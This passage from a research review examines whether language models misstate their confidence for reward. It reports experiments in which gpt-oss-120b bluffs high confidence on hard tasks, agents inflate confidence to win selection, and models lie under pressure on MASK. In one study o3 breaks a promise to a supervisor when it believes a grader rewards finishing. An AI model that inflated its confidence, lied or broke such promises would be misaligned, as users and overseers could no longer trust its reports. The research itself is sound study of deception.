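In the last round, a strategic agent has no later rounds to consider, so it always reports high confidence if the user acts on such reports. In the example, the user can still find these reports useful. Half of all tasks are easy, and every agent reports high confidence on those. The half of agents that are strategic also report high confidence on hard tasks. Two thirds of high reports therefore come from easy tasks, and the user can expect success after 62% of high reports, just above the 60% she needs.

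In the first round the agent also has to consider what a failure would do to its reputation. Suppose that all strategic agents bluff and the user knows it. A failure after a high report then lowers her belief in the agent's honesty from 50% to 13%. In the second round she would expect a high report to succeed only 45% of the time, so she would do the task herself. A bluff on a hard task therefore earns the first fee for certain but the second only if the agent gets lucky, which happens 15% of the time. Admitting that the task is hard gives up the first fee but secures the second, because only an honest agent would admit it. The bluff is better if

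δ + 0.15(1 − δ) > 1 − δ

which holds when δ is above about 0.46. Beyond that point, the best reply is full inflation, meaning that the agent reports high confidence on every task.

An agent with a better reputation for honesty can bluff more safely. If the user is initially 90% sure that the agent is honest, a failure after a high report lowers this to 57%, but she still expects the next high report to succeed 62% of the time. The agent loses nothing from the failure, so full inflation is its best reply at any δ. Arghal and colleagues call a reputation robust if it survives a failure in this way, and fragile if a single failure would ruin it.

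A patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs on some hard tasks and admits to others. If all strategic agents always bluffed, an agent would do better to admit that a task was hard, because the admission would prove its honesty. If none bluffed, the admission would only make the agent look less able, so bluffing would be better. With even odds that an agent is honest and even odds that it is able, Arghal and colleagues' formulas imply that strategic agents bluff on about 65% of their hard tasks. At that rate, the user is indifferent between trusting and not trusting an agent that has just admitted to a hard task.

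Arghal and colleagues cite an economics paper by Sobel (1985), which showed that an adviser may be more honest over repeated dealings in order to build credibility. Reputation is a weaker check on dishonesty here, because the user can't tell a bluff from bad luck and sees an outcome only when she delegates.

### When it pays to look unsure

An agent with an easy task gains from reporting low confidence only if the user trusts low reports at least as much as high ones. Arghal and colleagues found an equilibrium where this happens when 30% of agents are honest, 70% are able, and δ is 0.25. Strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 58% of their hard tasks. Agents then succeed 61% of the time after a low report and 53% after a high one, so the user is right to delegate only after a low report.

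This reversal requires strategic agents to outnumber honest ones, because honest agents work against it by reporting high confidence on all their easy tasks. The same beliefs also support an ordinary equilibrium in which strategic agents inflate their confidence, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a real agent and user would reach.

### What the model did

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Their prompt describes the user and how she reasons, but no person or model plays her. They told the model "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and explained that a strategic agent's "signal need not match its true probability, in either direction." The central instruction is "Choose your signal to maximize your total weighted payoff over 2 rounds." Before choosing, the model must write down the payoff it expects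 in each round from each of the two reports.

The researchers combined five levels of the user's belief in honesty with five levels of her belief in ability, from 10% to 90%, into 25 belief states. They tested each state at four values of δ. In each of the 100 combinations, the model faced an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. Of the 4,000 replies, 3,999 were usable.

The model reported high confidence on 56.0% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98.3% of the easy ones. Its bluffing rate was at least 50% in 75 of the 100 combinations and reached 90% in at least one. The table compares these rates with the theory.

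| User's starting beliefs | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation (7 states), model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust reputation, theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile reputation (9 states), model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile reputation, theory (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too little trust to delegate (9 states), model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

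In the last group, the user never delegates in equilibrium, so the theory makes no prediction.

At δ = 0.65, the theory predicts full inflation in all 16 robust and fragile states, but the model bluffed on only 71.6% of hard tasks. As predicted, it bluffed more in the fragile states once δ passed the threshold of 0.46, but it also did so in the robust states, where the theory predicts no change.

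In the fragile states at low δ, the model's average rate is close to the theory's, but this is largely a coincidence. The predicted rates for the nine states range from 14% to 93%, depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates range only from 52% to 62%. The model's rates varied with how much the present was worth, but hardly with the differences in reputation that should have mattered within this group.

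The model also reported a low chance of success on easy tasks only 33 times, too few to test the theory of under-reporting. And because the only possible reports were 85% and 15%, a model inclined to exaggerate by 10 points could only report the true figure or one that was off by 70 points.

### Why it bluffed less than the theory predicts

The payoffs the model wrote down help explain the shortfall. Dividing its expected first-round payoff by the fee gives its implied estimate of the chance of delegation. This estimate averaged only 67.8% in cases where the user would certainly have delegated after a high report. The model also underestimated its second-round payoff. With a robust reputation, it would have earned the next fee whatever happened, but on hard tasks it expected only 44% of that fee after either report.

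The model's choices were consistent with these mistaken expectations. In 2,746 replies, one of the two reports was more profitable by the model's own figures, and the model chose that report 95.2% of the time. In the other 1,253, the figures were tied. Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's bluffing rates across the 100 combinations with those of an agent that always picks the more profitable report. The correlation was 0.02 when the agent used the true payoffs and 0.76 when it used the payoffs the model had written down.

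A mistaken view of the user is therefore a plausible reason for the restraint, but the evidence has the same weakness as the debaters' notes. The model wrote its payoffs and its report in a single reply, so it may have chosen payoffs to fit a report it was already going to give.

Asking for the payoffs also changed the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues ran the same 100 combinations with four other prompts, and the bluffing rate ranged from 62% to 86%, so the headline figure of 56% is the lowest of the five. The rate was highest when the prompt neither described the user's reasoning nor explained how this round's report affects the next. The model bluffed often under all five prompts, but how often depended on the prompt.

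### Real questions

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when the model has to judge its own chances. They gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. The model answered each question twice, once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and once inside the game. The confidence it gave outside the game stands in for q. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers, drawn from 478 different questions.

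| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers given 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled to 19.2 points in the game, mostly because accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Confidence rose by 3.5. If the plain confidence is the model's belief, only about 3.5 points of the overconfidence in the game are misreporting, and the rest is miscalibration. Arghal and colleagues could not find out why accuracy fell. They tried shortening the game prompt, lifting its limit on reply length, and removing its instruction to reason about the user, but accuracy was still about 6 points lower each time.

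The average change was small, but confidence changed more on the questions the model found hard. On 200 of the 1,088 pairs, its plain confidence was below 0.6, the level above which delegating is worthwhile. In the game, it stated at least 0.6 on 65% of these. On the other 888 pairs, its confidence fell below 0.6 only 6.6% of the time. As a result, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers halved, which would have made it harder for a user to tell which answers to trust.

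Some of that 65% is probably ordinary variation. A model that states an unusually low confidence the first time will tend to state a higher one the second time, even with nothing at stake. Asking again with a plain prompt, a neutral re-report, would show how much of the movement this explains. Arghal and colleagues repeated some questions with a plain prompt padded to the length of the game prompt, but they report only that accuracy held up and don't say how far confidence moved.

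The game also made the model's reports coarser: 94% were multiples of 0.1 and 56% were exactly 1, whereas 10% of its plain reports were multiples of 0.1. Some of the lost information may therefore come from rounding up to 1, which could be strategic or just a response to a long prompt about signals.

### What the bluffing costs the user

Compared with doing the work herself, the user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. Believing one bluff therefore loses her as much as she gains from nearly two good delegations.

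In a single round where half the tasks are easy and the agent bluffs at the measured rates, a user who takes its reports at face value would earn 0.497 on average. That is slightly less than the 0.500 she would earn with no agent, and an honest agent would raise her average to 0.625.

If she knows exactly how often the agent bluffs, she can work out that a high report leads to success 59.6% of the time. That is just short of the 60% she needs, so she does every task herself and earns 0.500. She recovers only 0.003 of the 0.128 she was losing. She can't recover the rest because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough to act on.

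Arghal and colleagues do this calculation for both rounds and all 100 combinations, with honest and strategic agents in the proportions the user expects. A user who trusts the reports loses 68% of what an honest agent would have gained her. Of that loss, 71% comes from destroyed information, and she can't recover it by being more sceptical. She could avoid the other 29% if she knew how often strategic agents bluff.

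These percentages depend on several assumptions. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where two thirds of the loss occurs. They also applied the bluffing rates of a model playing an able agent to less able agents. In a smaller test, the model bluffed about 11 points less often when told it was less able. Other versions of the prompt, however, raise the loss to as much as 85%.

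A larger share of able agents reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user does worse than with no agent unless at least 64% are able. Even if all are able, she loses 36% of the possible gains.

### One model and a client

All these results come from gpt-oss-120b, which is fairly old by late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models is from Hasani Balyani and colleagues, who also told the sender the true number. They first tested four models and have since added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The added models also mostly reported the true number plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. They could produce the vaguer messages that are best in theory when the prompt told them how many intervals to use, but they didn't do so unprompted. So gpt-oss-120b is not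 the only model that misreports a number it has been given. In both studies, the models moved their reports in the profitable direction but didn't work out the best strategy.

By contrast, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that several frontier models changed neither their stated confidence nor how often they declined to answer. They almost never declined, even when the penalty was so large that declining most questions would have been the best policy. That experiment penalised wrong answers, while Arghal and colleagues rewarded the confidence report itself and told the model to maximise its reward. Models may respond to a payoff mainly when the prompt emphasises it.

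The listener in the Confidence Game is a client, who wants accurate information and can walk away. A debating opponent has opposed interests and can't hire or dismiss the debater, so the experiment can't show whether a model would exaggerate to intimidate a rival. The model also saw only the first round, so it never experienced the consequences of a bluff. The results show how it responds to a description of a reputation at risk, which may differ from how it would behave after losing a client's trust.

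### Whose objective it was

The prompt described the model as strategic, told it to maximise its payoff, and said that its report need not be true, so the model may have been playing a part. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating an objective that a prompt assigns to a role as the model's own. He compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script and may deceive the listener, though whoever wrote the script planned the deception.

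Shkolnikov also describes weaker explanations that researchers should rule out first, and the Confidence Game provides fairly good evidence against them. One is chance, since a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes say something false. But random errors would affect easy and hard tasks alike, and the model misreported 56% of hard tasks and under 2% of easy ones. Another is a preference for a particular false answer regardless of its benefits. A habit of claiming high confidence would produce the same lopsided errors, but it would not explain why the model bluffed about 15 percentage points more often when δ rose from 0.05 to 0.65 while the task and the true probability stayed the same. The payoff therefore influenced at least some of the bluffing.

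It is harder to tell whether the model was pursuing that payoff or playing a character. In an early version of the prompt, which gave the payoffs but didn't explain the user's aims, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent says the opposite of the truth, and it reported low confidence on easy tasks to win the work. Arghal and colleagues left this version out of their results, but the model's behavior suggests that it was partly working out what a "strategic" character is supposed to do.

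*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same doubt about research on lying in general. A model may take a scenario that encourages deception as an invitation to role-play, and newer and larger models tended to find most of the scenarios in one popular test unconvincing. Some evidence also suggests that instructed and unprompted lying only partly overlap inside a model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared the patterns of internal activity that accompany each in Llama-3.1-70B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far above the 0.011 expected by chance but well short of 1.

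The objection limits what the experiment shows about the model's own inclinations, but the misreporting still isn't miscalibration, because the model knew the true probability and reported a different one more often when the incentive to do so was stronger. It makes little difference to a client whether the objective came from training or from the company that wrote the agent's instructions, and a company paid for each task could easily write such instructions. Shkolnikov himself counts a deliberate falsehood as deceit even if someone else supplied the objective behind it.

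It is unknown how much the model would bluff if it only knew about the fee, because Arghal and colleagues report no version that keeps the payoffs but drops the word "strategic" and the permission to misreport. A bluffing rate still near 56% in that version would mean that the fee was enough to cause the bluffing, while a rate near zero would mean that the model had been following its assigned role. They also report no version that pays the agent when the user does the task herself. In that version, a model that was pursuing its payoff should start reporting easy tasks as hard.

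## Fixing the belief and changing only what the number earns

In the Confidence Game, the model's overconfidence on mathematics questions doubled mainly because it solved each question again inside the game and got fewer right. Researchers can avoid this by having a model answer once, keeping that answer fixed, and varying only the reward for its stated confidence. Zhou and colleagues did this in October 2026 with agents competing for a coordinator's attention.

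They first had each agent produce its contribution, recorded it with the supporting evidence and the agent's confidence, and held all three fixed. They then gave the same model this material, described a payoff, and asked for a final confidence. They repeated this with a different payoff. The contribution's chance of being right is the same both times, so any systematic difference between the final numbers must come from the payoff or the words that describe it.

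The first reported confidence is a noisy proxy for the belief q. Suppose an agent says 60% at first and, when asked again with nothing at stake, is equally likely to say 45% or 75%. Its second reports still average 60%, but each is 15 points away from the first. A researcher who compared reports made under a payoff only with the first report would count those 15 points as misreporting. Zhou and colleagues therefore included a neutral re-report as a control.

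### Six agents and two places

Six agents searched for web documents relevant to each of 200 queries. Two agents ran on each of three models: the small open-weight Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both from 2025, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only documents from the two agents that stated the highest confidence would be passed on. The agents had no tool for working out the best number to state. Each condition produced 1,200 reports.

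| Payoff | Average change from neutral | Average distance from first confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral re-report) | 0 | 18.5 points | 0.0% |
| Benefit from selection | +21.8 points | 38.7 points | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection plus a Brier score | +7.0 points | 22.5 points | 51.6% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two increases are 19.6 to 24.9 points and 5.3 to 8.8 points. This is good evidence of misreporting, even though the agents' first confidences were poor. The Brier score was 0.138 for DeepSeek but above 0.5 for both Qwen models, which would have scored 0.25 by always reporting 50%. Those errors were the same under every payoff, so they can't explain the increases.

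The neutral re-reports differed from the first confidence by 18.5 points on average, so a distance nearly as large as the 22.5 points in the last row appears with nothing at stake. Without the neutral re-reports, the 22.5 points would look like a serious distortion that the Brier score had failed to prevent. The average signed change from neutral measures the payoff's effect better than subtracting one distance from the other does, because noise and inflation can cancel out in a single report.

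Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the neutral numbers were higher or lower than the first ones on average. If they were all lower, the selection reports would have been only about 3 points above the first confidence. The payoff would still have raised the numbers by 21.8 points, but it would be much less clear that agents had claimed more than they believed.

The crossing rates are harder to interpret. They cover only agents whose first number was below the cutoff for the top two, and Zhou and colleagues don't say how many there were. None crossed in the neutral condition, which is odd because numbers there moved by 18.5 points on average. Perhaps the neutral numbers mostly fell, or the agents whose numbers moved most were far from the cutoff. The 95.8% rate suggests that nearly every agent with something to gain raised its number enough to cross, but the 21.8-point increase is the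 more reliable result.

### Why the Brier score worked better than it should have

As shown earlier, exaggerating by d is worthwhile when b > ηd², where b is the selection benefit and η is the weight on the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues set both to 1, so any exaggeration short of going from 0% to 100% was worthwhile if it led to selection. Agents that calculated correctly would have crossed the cutoff as often with the Brier score as without it, but with it the crossing rate fell by almost half.

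Some of this restraint probably came from the agents not calculating the payoffs. In a separate test, the agents could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% of them crossed despite the Brier score. Mentioning a score for accuracy may make models more careful even when the score is too weak to give honest reports the highest expected payoff. If so, the protection could shrink as models get better at calculating payoffs.

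Zhou and colleagues froze only a recorded number, so motivated belief could still explain the results, because an agent that stands to gain from being selected may reread its evidence more generously. Asking again with no payoff, after the payoff report, would help detect this. The neutral condition removes the description of the payoff along with the payoff itself, so it can't separate the effect of the incentive from the suggestive effect of reading about a competition. A fixed payment, described at similar length, would be a closer control.

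The published results also don't show which models inflated their reports. Four of the six agents ran on small models, and the breakdown by model covers only reports that an optimising program chose for the agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have exaggerated as much as the Qwen models, or much less.

### Inflated numbers from a model that never saw the payoff

An agent in that experiment could at least read what a high number would earn. In the experiment that Lovén and colleagues published in May 2026, the model had no such information. They had Qwen-2.5-7B attempt 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, 32 times each for each of five random seeds. Only afterwards did a program choose one attempt per task, a method known as Best-of-N selection. The program kept the attempt with the highest value of

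−w_C(r − y)² + w_A if r is at or above the cutoff

and left out the w_A bonus if r was below it. The first term is the Brier penalty, and y records whether the attempt was actually right. Suppose the program has three wrong attempts to choose from, the cutoff is 70%, w_C is 1 and w_A is 0.5.

| Confidence of the attempt | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.30 | −0.30 |
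| 72% | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| 95% | −0.90 | −0.40 |

The model produces the same three attempts with or without the bonus. The program keeps the attempt at 55% without the bonus and the one at 72% with it. This selection makes it look as if the model had raised its confidence just enough to win approval.

Lovén and colleagues tried 540 configurations, combining six values of N from 1 to 32, six bonus weights, three cutoffs and the five seeds. With no bonus, the Brier score fell from about 0.55 with one attempt to 0.27 when choosing from 32. Adding the largest bonus then made it 41% worse. On tasks the model got right less than 70% of the time, 65.8% of the chosen attempts had a confidence between the 70% cutoff and 80%, compared with 18.6% when there was only one attempt. The inflation stopped growing once w_A reached w_C, which makes sense because a bonus that large outweighs any Brier penalty.

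When a program chose attempts at random, 19.2% remained in the same range and the effect of the bonus disappeared. This rules out the explanation that merely drawing more attempts inflates confidence. All five hypothesis tests also led to the same conclusions on Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

Confidence here was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, not a number it stated. Lovén and colleagues had first tried stated confidence, but the model stated 100% in 93% of the chosen attempts and 95% in the rest, which left almost no variation to select on. The program also had access to the right answers, which a deployed system usually doesn't. The experiment shows how selection can inflate a confidence signal, but it can't establish how often this happens in products.

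### What "strategic" has to mean

The reward for high numbers raises the numbers that the Best-of-N system reports, so the system as a whole misreports strategically. The model inside it does not, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the reward. Someone who saw only the chosen outputs couldn't tell this system from an agent that had read the rules and bluffed.

The difference affects which repair works. Changing the selection rule would fix the Best-of-N system immediately, while telling the model to be honest would not help. A company could unknowingly create the same problem, for instance by showing customers only the answers that sound most certain.

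Training that rewards approval can teach a model to state higher numbers. If the model learned to do this everywhere, a neutral re-report would be as inflated as a report made for a reward, and the error would count as miscalibration. If it learned to do this only where a high number seems useful, the frozen-belief design would detect a gap between the two reports. Neither outcome requires the model to reason about its interests, so the 21.8-point increase shows that the agents were sensitive to the payoff, but not that they planned to mislead anyone.

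### Neutral answers and answers under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for factual statements. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, and another gives the model a reason to say something false, for example while writing a press statement. The benchmark defines a lie as an answer under pressure that contradicts the model's neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer is true.

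They asked each neutral question three times and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers disagreed, they recorded the model as having no belief and did not count a lie. This serves much the same purpose as a neutral re-report, but it sets unstable cases aside, whereas Zhou and colleagues measure the instability.

Lying rates for ten leading models of the time ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. After removing the pressure, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases, so most of the lies are unlikely to have come from simple confusion.

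Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. Instructing models to be truthful helped only somewhat, raising the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points. The link between size and lying may partly reflect the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying, and larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their answers could be counted as lies.

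Measurement error also limits fine comparisons. The automated labels agreed with manual ones on 86.4% of 150 examples. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) asks the pressured question three times as well and takes the majority answer, which reduces one source of noise. It still attributes a few percentage points of its lying rates to labelling errors.

Newer models vary widely in honesty. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of seven recent models fit the old pattern of being accurate without being honest, but two were much more honest than the trend predicted. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its own coding model an honesty score of about 45% and gpt-oss-120b 88.3%, leaving out cases without a clear belief.

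That last figure is striking because gpt-oss-120b bluffed on 56% of hard tasks in the Confidence Game. Refusing to state false facts under pressure evidently doesn't guarantee honest confidence numbers, at least when the prompt states that the model's number need not be true. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found a weaker mismatch of the same kind. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high MASK scores but won about as often as the average model when playing the impostor in a game of deception.

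MASK is also less precise than the frozen-belief design. Its pressure prompts can change the model's role, audience and instructions all at once, so when the model lies, we can tell that the situation mattered but not which part of it did. Because MASK compares definite claims, it will also miss a model that is 70% confident but reports 85%.

### Recording a view before the audience appears

Debate researchers can use the same order of events. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models chose which side of a subjective question they preferred to defend before the researchers described a judge with the opposite view. The models then tended to choose the judge's side over their own. Subjective questions have no correct answer, so researchers can't measure calibration, but they can still measure whether a model departs from its earlier view.

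The recorded preference also let the researchers compare a model's arguments for the side it believed with its arguments for the other side. Models were more persuasive on the side they believed, but their arguments for the other side got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. Looking for weak arguments would therefore be a poor way to catch a debater that had changed sides to please its audience.

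A related experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the reward. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its developers valued honesty but that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish the task.

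A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that acted mainly on its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The researchers used training to teach the model what the grader rewarded because a model that reads this in a prompt may suspect a test. Role-play is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the Confidence Game, where the prompt described the model as strategic. The experiment measured broken promises rather than inflated probabilities, but the same method could give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether stating high confidence gets them selected.

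### Praise for caution or competence

Even changing what the prompt praises may affect how sure a model sounds. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics problems with two kinds of prompt, one praising caution and the other confident, concise answers. They ran each version 24 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

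The model hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of its answers when the prompt praised caution and in 4.2% when the prompt praised competence. It gave four wrong but confident answers with the caution prompt and eight with the competence prompt. With so few runs, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The model also solved the problems again each time. At the higher level of effort, it got 79.2% right when the prompt praised caution and 66.7% when it praised competence, a difference of three answers. Some of the drop in confident errors may therefore reflect fewer errors overall. Keeping the answers fixed and asking only for a confidence number under each kind of praise would show how much of the change was in how the model reported its confidence.

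## Inferring belief from bets, moves and internal signals

In the frozen-belief experiments, researchers learned about a model's belief q by asking for a number. They can also try to infer q from how much the model bets, which move it makes in a game, what a classifier reads from its internal activations, or the probability it assigns to its own words. If one of these measures reliably gave q, a stated confidence above q would directly reveal misreporting. But these measures often differ from stated confidence even when the model has nobody to mislead.

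### What the size of a bet reveals

The simplest procedure is to offer a bet at a price. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if a claim is true. If an agent cares only about its expected winnings and buys the ticket, it must think the claim is more than 60% likely. Repeating the offer at other prices narrows the range of probabilities the agent could have in mind. The amount an agent stakes can reveal more, but only if the researcher knows how the agent turns beliefs into stakes.

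In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. Each predictor started with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning or losing that amount. Three runs per predictor gave 5,400 bets in total.

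| Stake | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were clearly more reliable, but the stakes can't be converted into probabilities. At even odds, a tiny stake would normally suggest a belief near 50%, yet predictions with tiny stakes were right 74% of the time. The budget may explain this, because a predictor had to spread its money over 150 bets in each round and might stake little on a prediction it thought likely if it was surer of others. A predictor that cared only about its expected winnings in the first round would have put nearly everything on its ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the rest. Qwen once staked a single coin on every prediction in a round, so those stakes don't show which predictions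 it trusted more.

Part of the pattern also comes from timing, because later bets were both larger and better informed. The predictors won money as they went, so they could afford to raise their average stake from about 6,700 in the first of the four rounds to 29,000 in the last. They also saw the results after each round, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Timing can't explain the whole pattern, because no predictor got more than 89.3% right in any round, while the largest bets were right 98.8% of the time.

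Todasco did not also ask the predictors for probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether their stakes agreed with the probabilities they would have stated. The predictors were also judging other models, four of which were right at least 90% of the time, so a large bet on one of those four was fairly safe whatever the question.

### Accepting or declining work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, recorded both the models' stated confidence and their decisions. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. Before attempting a task, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were within the models' ability.

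An agent that cares only about expected profit should accept whenever its chance is above 50%. A cautious agent will want a higher chance, so the researchers looked for the cutoff that best separated each model's accepted contracts from its declined ones. They let the cutoff vary with how much the model had already won or lost. At the cutoff, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

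p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here p is the cutoff, w is the model's profit so far, and u is the value the model places on a given profit. Suppose the cutoff is 70% when the profit is zero. If a profit of zero has value 0 and a profit of one dollar has value 1, then a one-dollar loss must have a value of −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. The model would then behave as if losing a dollar were about 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good.

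All the models largely accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was above a cutoff and declined them otherwise, and all appeared averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated chances, and that profits suffered because those chances were too high. The test somewhat overstates how well the cutoffs fit, since the researchers chose them using the same decisions they then tested. If a model accepted 95% of its contracts, a cutoff of zero would match at least 95% of its decisions, whatever chances it stated.

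The decisions alone don't show whether a model is cautious or overstates its confidence. A model that accepts contracts only when it states at least 70% confidence may believe that number and dislike losses, or it could equally be indifferent to risk and believe 50% when it says 70%. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, learned to accept only about half the contracts, while its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion, but the model's belief may have fallen further than its stated confidence. The models were also instructed to decline contracts they weren't confident about, which alone could have raised the cutoff.

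### Acting against a stated confidence

Other experiments found much less agreement. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, it gave each model the market's probability and $100 to bet. A model should bet on Yes if its own probability for the event is higher than the market's, and otherwise on No.

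At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated confidence favoured, and for the GPT models the share was often below half. Pal and colleagues call this mismatch the action-belief gap. An inability to bet probably does not fully explain it, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when the event was a fair coin toss.

Random errors alone would usually leave the match rate at half or above, so a lower rate suggests a systematic cause. Some models may bet on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and the market gives it 20%, the better bet is Yes, even though No is more likely. The coin toss can't reveal this mistake, because its two outcomes are equally likely. In the betting prompt, the model also had to make a new estimate after seeing the market's number. It might reasonably move its estimate toward the market's,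 but that should make its bet smaller without reversing it.

Two further tests used actions other than bets. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should search less and defend its answer more when its confidence is high. Pal and colleagues measured this consistency with a rank correlation, where +1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relation. Most scores were positive but well below 1. In the test where users challenged answers, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.44.

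A well-calibrated model can still act inconsistently, because calibration depends only on whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, not on how it acts. If a model is right on 80% of the questions where it gives 80% confidence, and on 40% of those where it gives 40%, it is calibrated even if it searches equally often in both groups. Good calibration didn't guarantee consistent action in the experiments, where the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. With at most seven models to compare, that estimate is too imprecise to show that the two are unrelated.

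The difference from the contract experiment may come from whether the researchers asked their questions together. Barkan and colleagues requested the chance of success and then the decision in a single reply, so the model could make one fit the other, as with the debaters' notes and bets. Pal and colleagues asked in separate conversations. When they added a request to state confidence alongside the initial answer, consistency in the user-challenge test rose by 0.19 if they measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 if they used token probabilities.

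### Moves in games with hidden information

Card games let researchers calculate what a player should believe about an opponent's hand, and which move is best given that belief. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, did this for three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters playing five games, including two simple forms of poker. At each turn, they asked the model for a move, then made a separate call, which did not include the move, to ask for probabilities over the opponent's hidden state.

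The models' moves were the best response to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. In situations where a model's moves varied with the state of the game, agreement was 19 points above chance for Qwen, 17 points above for Mistral and 4 points below for OLMo. The two calls described the opponent differently, so the wording may explain some of the disagreement. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the model ignored its stated belief or acted on a different, unstated one.

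Sometimes a model's moves carried no information about its beliefs. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where a near-optimal player varied its action, the model's action never varied with the state of the game. A model that always bets, for example, will bet whether it believes its hand is good, believes it is bad, or has no view. The order of the options can also affect the choice of move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that a model often gave the best action a probability above 90% when the prompt listed that action first, and a much lower one when it came second.

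Researchers also cannot safely assume that a player believes what the evidence supports. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that this assumption fails for at least one older model. They asked Llama-3.1-70B for 1,084 beliefs during two-player poker and compared them with probabilities calculated by Bayes' rule from the cards and the betting. The model gave weak hands a 17% probability when the calculated figure was 66%. Its beliefs changed three to six times too much as the game went on, and the changes had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06).

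*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. Capturing this royal piece wins the game. Each turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The opponent was a fixed program that did not use those probabilities, so the model could gain nothing by misstating them.

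The table covers captures on squares where the model had put the chance of finding the royal piece at about 50% or more.

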